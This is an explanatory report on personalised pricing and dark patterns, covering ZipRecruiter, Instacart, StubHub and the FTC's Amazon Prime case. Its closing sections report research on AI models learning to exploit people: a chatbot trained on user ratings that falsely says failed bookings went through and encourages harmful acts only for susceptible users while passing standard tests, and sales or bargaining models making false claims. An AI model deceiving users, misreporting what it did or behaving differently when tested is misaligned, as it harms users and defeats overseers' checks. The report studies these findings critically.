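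A single price can protect a customer who misjudges a product's value. If competition held everyone's price at 40 dollars, she would still gain by buying something worth 50. Personalised pricing removes this protection, but only if the shop has some market power. If she compares prices and finds the product elsewhere at a lower price, say 45 dollars, she will buy it there. A seller would therefore like to know which customers compare prices. Bar-Gill notes that critics accused the insurer Allstate of setting prices partly by how likely each customer was to compare insurers.

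He mentions other limits. Customers who get low prices can resell some products to those who would get high ones, and people resent learning that a neighbour paid less. Experience should also correct many mistakes about the quality of things people buy every week, so the argument is more worrying for gym memberships and credit cards than for cereal.

Some customers make the opposite mistake and undervalue a product. If a product is worth 80 dollars to someone who thinks it is worth 50, a personalised price of 50 leaves her 30 dollars better off. Bar-Gill expects this to be less common, because sellers have good reason to correct customers who undervalue their products and little reason to correct those who overvalue them.

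### Evidence that many buyers can pay less

The best evidence in favour of personalised prices comes from ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022) reports two experiments that Dubé and Misra ran there in 2015 with small employers signing up for the first time.

In the first, they quoted 7,867 employers one of ten monthly prices at random, from 19 to 399 dollars. At the existing price of 99 dollars, 24 percent subscribed, compared with 11 percent at 399 dollars. The higher price still brought in more revenue, about 44 dollars per employer quoted instead of 24. An extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the old price was far too low to maximise profit.

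Employers had also answered questions about themselves and the job, such as its location, its category and whether it came with medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and trained a model to estimate *q*(*p*, *x*), the chance that an employer with characteristics *x* would subscribe at price *p*. The personalised price is roughly the one that maximises

*p* × *q*(*p*, *x*).

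The model predicted these results for each employer quoted a price:

| | Revenue | Benefit to employers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single price, $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised prices | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised prices, capped at $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personalised prices raised profit by 19 percent over the best single price, 327 dollars, and by 86 percent over the old price of 99 dollars. The total benefit to employers fell by 25 percent, and they lost more than ZipRecruiter gained. Yet 63 percent of employers got a price below 327 dollars. The employers who lost were those willing to pay the most, and they tended to be larger.

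With the cap, the total benefit fell by only 2 percent and profit still rose by 8 percent. The capped figures are also more reliable, because about a quarter of the uncapped prices were higher than any price in the experiment, and one was $6,292.

The second experiment tested the capped prices on new customers. These prices brought in 41.59 dollars per employer, compared with 37.79 from a single price of 249 dollars and 22.57 from the old price. The gain over the single price was close to what the model had predicted, though there is some chance it was luck.

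Whether most employers gained from personalised prices depends on which single price is used for comparison. Dubé and Misra used 327 dollars because a company that understood its customers would eventually charge about that much. But ZipRecruiter settled on 249 dollars and kept that price for years. The median personalised price was 277 dollars, so more than half the employers would have paid more than 249 dollars, and none would have paid less than the original 99.

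If ZipRecruiter had been certain to raise its single price to 327 dollars anyway, the case for personalised prices would be fairly good, at least for someone who cares most about the buyers who get the least from the service. Dubé and Misra found that personalised prices did better than the single price when those buyers were given enough extra weight. They also found that limiting the data ZipRecruiter could use sometimes left employers worse off than letting it use all the data.

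But the buyers in this experiment were businesses hiring staff, not individual shoppers. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, appears to be referring to the experiment when it says that more than 60 percent of "individual consumers" pay less under personalised pricing, mainly shoppers with tighter budgets or less urgent needs.

Dubé and Misra also infer the benefit to employers from how much they were willing to pay. If some employers overestimated how many good candidates they would get, the calculation counts that mistake as a benefit. The experiment never measured what the service turned out to be worth, so its results can't be used to answer Bar-Gill's objection.

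### The Instacart price tests

Instacart is an American company that takes online grocery orders for supermarkets. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, reported an investigation of Instacart's prices carried out with Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers filled identical baskets of 18 to 20 items at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Four of the five tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable data.

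About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 percent.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this could cost a family of four about 1,200 dollars a year, roughly the difference between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. A family whose prices varied at random would lose much less. It is also unclear whether the tests raised prices on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62 percent of the volunteers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, but that may have been the normal price, with discounts for everyone else. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63 percent got one of the two lowest totals for their basket.

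Instacart said that it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. Ten retailers, it said, were using the tests to learn what mattered most to customers. Target wasn't one of Instacart's partners, but Instacart had been copying its public prices and testing how much to add to them.

The investigators' data fit this explanation. They checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. Volunteers sitting together in the conference room also got different prices. With 193 people, the investigators could have missed a small effect, and they lacked most of the data that Instacart holds. Still, the tests are not evidence that Instacart used personal data to set prices. Owens (2026), who co-wrote the report, told a Senate subcommittee that surveillance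 pricing means charging people different prices for the same item "based on personal data", which random tests don't do.

However, the random prices could be a step towards personalised pricing. Dubé and Misra also began by quoting prices at random, and needed only the employers' answers to turn the results into personalised prices. Groundwork Collaborative found that Instacart's pricing software could use customers' age, household income and purchase history in its experiments. Instacart said that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. It thereby admitted that personal data can affect what a customer pays, but not that it affected the prices in the tests.

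One finding was closer to exploitation than the price differences were. Every volunteer at one Safeway saw the same bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price next to it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, so the discount looked larger to some than to others. Anybody who bought the ketchup because of the larger discount may have been relying on a meaningless number. The investigators couldn't tell why the original prices differed.

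The report led to letters from Congress and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) compares their purpose to the way stores charge different prices in different places. Customers evidently disagreed, and their reaction is a good example of the resentment that Bar-Gill expected to limit personalised pricing, even though these prices probably weren't personalised.

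### What pricing firms can do

Shops often buy their pricing software from specialists. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight such companies to explain their products. The first staff findings, FTC (2025), draw on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics. Together they had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, car-rental companies and online casinos.

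Some pricing tools only set prices for a whole store or group of stores. Others track individual customers and can record where a customer is, how far she scrolls, which product names she highlights with her mouse, how much of a video she watches and what she leaves in her basket. They can combine this with her past purchases and information from data brokers. A shop can then change the price, offer or withhold a discount, or put more expensive products at the top of her search results.

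Several of the companies said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that profit margins rose by 1 to 4 percent. These are sales claims, and they cover general price-setting as well as personalised offers. Some of the companies disputed that their tools set individual prices.

The staff illustrated what the tools could do with invented cases:

- A pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway. This is the same reasoning as the casino's uplift model, which withholds a bonus from someone who would gamble without it.
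- A shop infers from a parent's choice of fast delivery for infant formula that she is in a hurry and cares less about price.
- A car dealer's touchscreen labels someone a first-time buyer who may be "less savvy", and the dealer promotes particular loans and maintenance products to her.

The parent in a hurry may not be making a mistake. If she knows the formula is cheaper elsewhere but wants it tonight, the shop is charging for urgency, which may be unkind but isn't exploitation in the sense used here. The car buyer is a clearer case, because the dealer would be choosing her because of what she doesn't know. He exploits her if the loan is bad and she takes it only because she can't recognise a better one.

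Neither case shows that anyone has done this. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the use cases in the staff findings are all hypothetical. The staff wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices. The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the findings, according to the FTC's announcement, and Ferguson argued in his dissent that the agency should have waited for a final report based on facts. He had a point, because the findings establish what the software can do but not how often shops use it to set individual customers' prices.

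### How much evidence there is

There is good evidence that shops hold the data needed to personalise prices. Consumer Reports' *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes profiles in which the supermarket chain Kroger guesses its loyalty members' income and household size, whether they are interested in going on a cruise, and whether they own a cat or a dog. The profiles alone don't show that Kroger uses these guesses to set prices. Such data also appears useful for pricing. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites 2020 research by Shiller, which found that browsing history alone is highly effective for estimating what people will pay.

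There is less evidence that prices respond to personal data, and much of it is old. Bar-Gill cites a 2014 study of 300 people's results on 16 shopping and travel sites. It found some personalisation on nine sites, with price differences of hundreds of dollars in some cases. Another study, from 2012, found that prices varied by as much as 166 percent depending on the customer's location. Location can reveal something about a customer, but it is a crude guide to what she misunderstands, and prices may also differ between locations because of delivery costs or local competition.

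A New York law now requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Ha (2025) reports in *New York state law takes aim at personalized pricing* that Uber has begun to show the notice, but it remains unclear how many online retailers personalise prices. The notice is better evidence of personalised pricing than a vendor's brochure, because a company has little reason to display it unless it personalises prices. But the company doesn't have to disclose which data it used or whether the price went up or down as a result.

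Customers have also gone to court. All About Cookies' *Companies Are Using Your Personal Data to Rip You Off. Here's Proof* (2026) lists an April 2026 suit alleging that JetBlue used customer data to influence fares, and a June suit against The Washington Post. These are allegations, despite the word "Proof" in the title. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC proposes policy statement on personalized pricing* (2026) describes a growing number of such class actions, which may eventually produce company documents.

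By August 2026 Ferguson was chairman of the FTC, and the agency was concerned that personalised pricing was spreading to products that used to have one price for everybody (Greenberg Traurig, *FTC seeks public comment on proposed policy statement regarding personalized pricing*, 2026). That month it proposed an enforcement policy covering prices based on a customer's estimated willingness to pay or likelihood of comparison shopping (Baker McKenzie, *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing*, 2026). In October it warned retailers about AI-powered personalised pricing (Broderick, *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing*, 2026). The agency's concern is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

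There is no clear public evidence that an online shop has raised a price because a particular customer seemed confused or hurried. But in Bar-Gill's argument, a shop can profit from customers' confusion without detecting it. If people who overestimate a product tend to browse in a certain way, a shop that uses browsing to predict what each customer will pay will charge them more. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to know what the customers who were charged the highest prices had expected from the product, and what they got.

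## Dark patterns: interfaces that profit from mistakes

A shop doesn't need data about a customer to profit from her mistakes, because it can design a page on which many people will make one. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not make if they understood them. The pre-ticked box on the car-rental page is an example. Four common designs rely on different mistakes:

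| Design | Example | The customer's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees revealed late | A 100-dollar ticket costs 120 dollars on the payment page | She compared prices that left out the fee |
| Pre-ticked boxes | The rental page adds a 12-dollar roadside package | She assumes she is buying only what she chose |
| False urgency | A countdown restarts whenever someone reloads the page | She believes that waiting will cost her the deal |
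| Obstructed cancellation | A button marked "End membership" opens a page of offers | She expected leaving to be as easy as joining, or thinks she has already left |

Similar designs can be harmless. A countdown to the real end of a sale gives customers useful information, and a pre-ticked box for something nearly everybody wants saves them a click. Some people who fail to cancel are bored rather than mistaken, as with the subscriptions Einav and colleagues studied, though they may have made a mistake when they joined.

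### How well dark patterns work

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered more than 1,700 American adults an identity-theft protection plan. The plan was free at first and then carried a monthly fee. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers took no payments and told them the truth afterwards. Each person saw one of three versions of the offer:

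| Version | How a participant could refuse | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dark pattern | Click "Decline" instead of "Accept" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Reject a pre-selected, "recommended" option, then confirm on another screen that she didn't want to protect her data | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Do the same, then sit through screens about identity theft and answer a confusing question | 41.9% |

When the researchers used dark patterns, raising the price made no detectable difference to how many people accepted. People who had understood and weighed the offer would have been less keen at the higher price. Still, some of the extra people who accepted may have wanted the plan and needed a push.

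Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark pattern than well-educated ones. A firm can therefore use a mild dark pattern to sort customers without any data about them. It shows everyone the same page, and those who don't see through it pay. Those who do can decline and keep using the site, so the firm isn't screening anyone out. Education is only a rough guide to who is naive in a particular deal, though.

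The aggressive version made participants angry, but the mild version did not. A firm that wants to keep its customers may therefore do better with the mild one.

A second experiment tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, but messages telling people to act now did not increase purchases. That is some evidence that false urgency is ineffective, but the product was an identity-theft plan, which can't sell out. A warning that only two seats are left on a flight may be more persuasive.

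### Late fees at StubHub

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on real purchases at the ticket website StubHub, involving several million people. One group saw prices with all fees included while they browsed, while the other saw the fees only after choosing a ticket.

Blake and colleagues found that people who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to buy, which implies that the average purchase was about 6 percent bigger. People bought more tickets and better ones, and the choice of better tickets accounted for at least 28 percent of the difference in revenue.

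Records of what people clicked showed that prices were hard to compare when fees appeared only on the payment page. Suppose a buyer with 200 dollars to spend picks a seat listed at 190, then finds at checkout that it costs 220. She can go back and look for a cheaper seat, but she would have to work out the fee on each one, so she pays the 220.

Every StubHub buyer saw the full price before paying, but for every 121 dollars the company took when it showed fees late, it would have taken only 100 by showing them upfront. About 17 percent of its revenue from the late-fee group therefore depended on when buyers learned the price. By the definition used for the rental firm, most of that revenue looks like exploitation.

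Blake and colleagues found that the effect persisted after a customer's first purchase, even among experienced users. Knowing about the fee also helps less here than at the rental firm, where an informed customer could cancel the extra. A StubHub buyer who expects the fee still has to pay it, and can only choose a cheaper seat. Canada has banned the practice for tickets, and Steve Tadelis, one of the researchers, says in *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021) that he can't think of a good reason for any country to allow it.

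### How automated testing can arrive at a dark pattern

StubHub's experiment compared two designs that people had chosen. A website can also run such comparisons continuously and let software act on the results:

1. A person or a language model writes several versions of a page.
2. The software shows each version to a random group of visitors.
3. It counts how many people in each group sign up or buy.
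4. It keeps the version that earns the most, tests variations on it, and repeats the process.

Suppose a shop sells a membership that costs $15 a month after a free trial. One version of the button is labelled "Start free trial, then $15 a month", and another "Get free delivery", perhaps because the writer wanted something shorter. The software shows each to 10,000 visitors. The clear button attracts 300 members, while the vague one attracts 300 similar members plus 200 people who think they are choosing a delivery option.

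The software records 500 sign-ups with the vague button and 300 with the other, so it keeps the vague one. A smaller price notice may get more sign-ups in the next round, and a fainter "No thanks" link may do the same in the round after that. The page ends up hiding both the price and the way to refuse, though nobody decided that it should. The software never measured whether people regretted signing up, asked for refunds or left later.

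Now suppose the shop waits to see what happens. People who meant to join pay for 20 months, or 300 dollars each. The other 200 notice the charge and cancel after three months, having paid 45 dollars each. Fifty of them are so annoyed that they stop using the shop altogether, and the shop loses 200 dollars in future profit from each.

| | Clear button | Vague button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees from people who meant to join | $90,000 | $90,000 |
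| Fees from people who joined by mistake | $0 | $9,000 |
| Profit lost from shoppers who leave | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $89,000 |

Counting cancelled memberships cuts the vague button's lead from 67 percent to 10 percent. Some lead remains because people who cancel after three months have still paid for those months. The clear button earns more only when the shop also counts the shoppers it lost. If 40 people had left instead of 50, the vague button would still have earned more. Refunding all 200 in full would have removed its advantage even if nobody had left.

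Counting departures therefore discourages only designs that customers notice and resent. If customers react as Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants did, the software might reject aggressive dark patterns and keep mild ones. It could also reduce departures by making cancellation harder. To rule out both results, the shop would have to measure understanding directly, for instance by asking a random sample of new members whether they know they have joined and what membership costs.

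### The Amazon Prime case

Amazon also tested its sign-up pages regularly, but people there knew what the tests were selecting for. In 2023 the FTC sued the company over Prime, its membership for fast delivery and streaming. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon tricked millions of people into joining and deliberately made it hard to leave. Members paid $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and their fees totalled $25 billion annually.

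Before checkout, Amazon showed shoppers a page they couldn't skip. In a 2018 version, clicking a large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started a free trial that turned into a paid membership. To refuse, a shopper had to find a less prominent link that said she did not want fast, free shipping. On phones, she could join without scrolling down to the notice that membership renewed automatically.

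Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", the name of Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. On a computer, a member who had found the Prime page had to:

1. click "Manage Membership";
2. click "End Membership", which did not end it;
3. click "Continue to Cancel" on a page about the benefits she had used;
4. click "Continue to Cancel" again on a page offering other ways to pay;
5. choose "End Now", the last of five options on the final page.

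Cancelling Amazon Prime took at least six clicks, including the one needed to reach the Prime page, whereas joining took one or two. An internal working group found that some customers left the process early because they wrongly thought they had already cancelled.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites an Insider report that cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced the process. Some members who stayed may have been glad to be reminded of their benefits. But according to the FTC, Amazon judged the process by how many cancellations it prevented, so a member who got lost counted as much of a success as one who changed her mind.

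The internal documents show something close to the testing loop, with managers making the final choice. In 2018 a team tested a page with a button labelled "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" option and the price displayed outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime department ended the project. In September 2020 Amazon made similar changes for American customers. By November it was clear that the changes would cause Prime to miss its financial goals, and in December managers decided to reverse them.

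Amazon's departments drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The Prime department opposed clearer pages, while the shopping-design department favoured them. Amazon judged Prime largely by its number of subscribers, and shopping design partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. A 2020 memo from within Prime recognised that the tests had focused too narrowly on sign-ups and paying members, and suggested also considering customers' trust and the value of the brand.

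Designers and researchers repeatedly warned Amazon's managers about these designs, so the company can't blame a program for finding them unnoticed. A draft memo from late 2020 described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Neil Lindsay, an executive responsible for Prime, reportedly told designers that people who had joined without realising it would see what a great programme it was and stay, and some probably did. The public version of the complaint blacks out Amazon's estimate of how many members didn't know they had joined, so outsiders can't tell how common the mistake was.

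On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing all of Prime's terms. The settlement order copied in *Amazon FTC Settlement Information* includes this finding. The parties still disputed whether cancellation was simple enough. The trial began on 22 September, and they settled that week, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) recounts.

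Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 per person, slightly less than three monthly payments. The $2.5 billion total equals about five weeks of Prime fees at the rate given in the complaint.

Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A spokesman said the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*), a claim that is hard to reconcile with the ruling on billing details.

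The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, give clear information about its price and renewal, and let customers cancel the same way they joined. None of the changes the FTC lists address how Amazon scores its tests. If Amazon still scores them by sign-ups, its designers will have the same reason as before to look for tactics the new rules don't cover.

### Dark patterns from language models

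Language models can write the pages that a shop tests. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people built pages for an invented online shop with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. Their requests were neutral, such as asking for changes that would make a sale more likely. All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. GPT-4 gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern about the results.

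GPT-4 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence of how often current models do the same. But it does show that a model asked to sell more can produce a dark pattern that nobody requested. GPT-4 had presumably learned from existing shops that countdowns and pre-ticked boxes are a normal part of selling.

A chatbot can also manipulate people in conversation. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models for six categories of dark patterns, including favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to become attached to the chatbot. It used 660 prompts, some written by hand and others generated by language models. Other models then judged the replies, and people checked samples of the judgments. On average, the models showed the dark pattern being tested in 48 percent of conversations, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent.

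Those scores are now also out of date, and they came from prompts written to provoke dark patterns, so they never measured how often ordinary users met one. The benchmark also uses the term more broadly than consumer law does. In the Amazon case, "sneaking" meant hiding the price or the renewal terms, but in *DarkBench* it means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to rewrite, which may mislead the user without earning anybody money. Favouring the developer's products is closer to exploitation, since a user who takes the advice as impartial may buy something worse or more expensive than they would otherwise have chosen.

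Even a model that rarely writes dark patterns could produce enough of them for an automated test to select one. If one page in 50 hides the price, a shop that tests 200 pages will include about four that do. If customers react as they did at StubHub, those four are likely to rank near the top in a test scored by sales. The software would also keep any trick that worked on customers' AI shopping assistants. The shop would therefore need to remove pages with dark patterns before the test.

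## Experiments in which AI systems learned to exploit people

A shop's automated tests can only select a dark pattern that a person or a language model has already written into a page, but a program trained by reinforcement learning can develop its own methods of exploiting people. Researchers have tested whether such programs find people's weaknesses when rewarded only for profit or approval, though in most of these experiments language models played the people.

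### Steering real people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used real participants, whom they recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A program that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than human volunteers can give it, so the researchers trained theirs in two stages:

1. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, until it could predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones.
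2. They had a second program practise on this imitation. The program controlled part of the task and earned a reward whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted.

The second program then faced new participants. In the first task, a participant chose between two squares in each of 100 rounds. Some choices paid her a cent and showed a smiley face. Before each round the program decided which squares would pay, and it earned a reward whenever she picked a particular square, say the left one. It had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square, so it couldn't simply make the left one pay in more rounds.

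The 157 participants picked the target square 70 percent of the time, though the two squares' equal payments might have suggested 50 percent. The program put payments behind the left square when a participant was likely to choose it, and used up the right square's payments when the participant was unlikely to choose that one. In simulations, it also exploited a habit of returning to the left after an unrewarded try on the right, by placing a payment on the right just after such a try, when it would probably go unseen.

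The program found this habit on its own by practising on the imitation, which the researchers had trained on the choices of 484 other people. The method was also specific to people. A program that had practised on a standard learning algorithm got the imitation to pick the target only 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the program that had practised on the imitation.

Another task more closely resembled a business transaction. In each of ten rounds a participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some to the program. The researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the program chose how much to return. If she sent 10 units and the program returned three-quarters of the resulting 30, she ended the round with 32.5 units. If it returned nothing, she ended with 10.

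A version of the program rewarded for its own earnings learned to repay generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and return nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that repaid at random. A participant who knew the plan would have stopped sending money in time, so part of the program's income came from exploiting participants' ignorance of it. A version trained the same way but rewarded for equal earnings narrowed the gap between its earnings and the participants'.

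In a third task, participants had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one. A program rearranged the order of the signals without seeing the participants' responses, and average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

The participants played very simple games for cents, whereas a shopper can compare prices or ask a friend. Dezfouli and colleagues also note that the model that imitates people may predict them badly in situations missing from the original records. Even so, the results are direct evidence that a program can learn a weakness from ordinary behaviour and use it on people it has never met.

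### Taking a learning buyer's gains

Giving a lot away early and collecting later also works on software that learns from its own results. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a buyer that chooses its bids with a learning algorithm. Many standard learning algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they almost never choose an option whose total results so far are clearly worse than another's.

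In a version of their example with 1,200 rounds, one buying program arrives at random each round. It values the item at 1 dollar a quarter of the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time, and 25 cents half of the time. It learns the price only after deciding whether to buy. With the best fixed price, for instance 25 cents, the seller would earn 300 dollars.

Instead, the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 dollar from then on.

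| Item's value to the program | Result per purchase while it is free | Result per purchase at $1 | Stops buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | +$1.00 | $0 | Never |
| $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | Only at the end |
| $0.25 | +$0.25 | −$0.75 | After round 800 |

The 50-cent program overpays for 600 rounds because its gains from the free period keep its total from buying positive. By the end it has lost everything it gained. Every program pays from round 601 to round 800, and half of the arrivals pay after that, with each period bringing in 200 dollars. The seller makes 400 dollars, a third more than with the best fixed price.

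With more bidding options, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that every program keeps buying and ends up with almost nothing. Over enough rounds, the seller's income approaches the item's full value to the buyers, here 600 dollars. The same scheme works whatever the buyers' values are, so the seller doesn't need to know them.

Some buyers can avoid this exploitation. The 50-cent program would have done better to copy the 25-cent one and leave after round 800. Braverman and colleagues construct a learning rule that makes this comparison by also checking how the buyer would have done if it had acted as though the item were worth less. Over many rounds, a seller facing buyers that use this rule can earn essentially no more than it would by charging the best fixed price. Buyers that never bid more than the item is worth to them are partly protected, although another scheme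 still takes 350 dollars from them in this example.

A person might stop as soon as the price jumped, but neither she nor the program could be sure the high price would last. The result matters most for software that bids repeatedly, such as the tools advertisers use to buy space beside search results. It shows only that a profitable scheme exists, because mathematicians designed this one, whereas the program in the trust game found its similar plan by itself.

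### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A developer can reward a chatbot for users' approval instead of money. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost nothing to collect, and some developers already train on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, and another language model decided how each user would rate the conversation. The researchers then trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely, and repeated the process several times.

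In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another experiment, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft. The researchers set up 2 percent of the users to approve if the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest to prefer sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 percent and behave properly with everyone else. The background information described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left that description out.

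An average can easily hide this. Suppose that before training, a chatbot gives harmful replies in 1 percent of conversations with each group. After training, the rate is 80 percent for susceptible users and still 1 percent for everyone else. If 200 of 10,000 conversations are with susceptible users, the chatbot gives harmful replies in 160 of those and in 98 of the other 9,800. The overall rate rises from 1 percent to 2.6 percent, which a developer might put down to chance or accept in exchange for better ratings.

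A standard test may miss even that small rise if its questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the chatbot trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible, and it scored no differently from the original model.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

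The researchers simulated all the users and decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that such users can affect what a chatbot learns even if they are rare, but it can't show how common they are in reality. The results also held for larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards.

### Sales pitches written to win customers

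In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for sales. The models wrote pitches for electronics listed on Amazon and were told to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers, who chose between two pitches for the same product. Some were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

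The researchers trained models in two ways. In the first, the model learned from the pitches that most customers preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model | Trained on | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
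| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

For example, the original model didn't mention the material in its pitch for a watch case. After training, it claimed the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the description.

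The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows of the table. The 14 percent is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks it found 2.54 percent misleading both before and after training. Qwen made more misleading pitches after training but won hardly any more contests, so customers don't seem to have preferred the misleading pitches.

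A second set of simulated customers, defined by details such as age and income, produced the clearest increase. Llama trained on pitches and comments won 57.1 percent of its contests, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent. Qwen, with the same training, won 57.8 percent and its misleading pitches barely increased, so a model can apparently learn to sell more without lying much more.

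The researchers also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. This suggests that persuasive skill learned on simulated customers carries over to real ones. It doesn't show that the false claims persuaded anyone, because most of the pitches contained none and no one bought anything. Simulated customers also never receive the watch case, so the model faced no penalty for promising silicone. Returns and bad reviews might discourage such claims in a real shop.

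### Later tests and training fixes

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether training for profit makes models less honest. The clearest evidence that it does comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), in which language models bargained while each side lacked some information. Models trained only for their own gain became better bargainers and less honest, whether they were buying or selling. Their wording stayed bland, but they made offers so extreme that the other side would have been better off walking away. When both sides had this training, the bargaining destroyed value overall.

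A seller can also raise its profit without such tactics. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a model to negotiate the sale of several products. At first the model made fewer deals because it turned down low opening offers, but the number recovered as it learned to make good counter-offers. It ended with a higher score than GPT-5.4, which closed more deals but accepted some poor ones. Refusing a low offer works just as well on a buyer who understands the product, though this doesn't prove that the seller was honest.

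*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training had only a small effect on how often a model deceived. The model did so in 21 percent of cases before training, 23 to 25 percent after training that favoured the business, and 17 or 18 percent after training that favoured honesty. In one case, a customer's charging station had arrived without its power adapter. The original model made a false claim to avoid a refund, while the model trained for honesty gave the refund. The training was light and the researchers ran it only twice, so more intensive training for profit might have a larger effect.

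More lying also doesn't necessarily bring more success. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had language models bid against each other for work. The better-performing models won 80 percent of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, these models deceived more often and won 66 percent of the time. They used some deception in both cases, so the result is evidence against excessive lying but doesn't show that honesty works better.

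The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training against manipulation has had mixed success, and warns that rewarding true statements can accidentally encourage subtler deception. One example is the chatbot that stopped inventing bookings and began talking users out of them. A seller trained to avoid false statements could likewise learn to leave out the fee.

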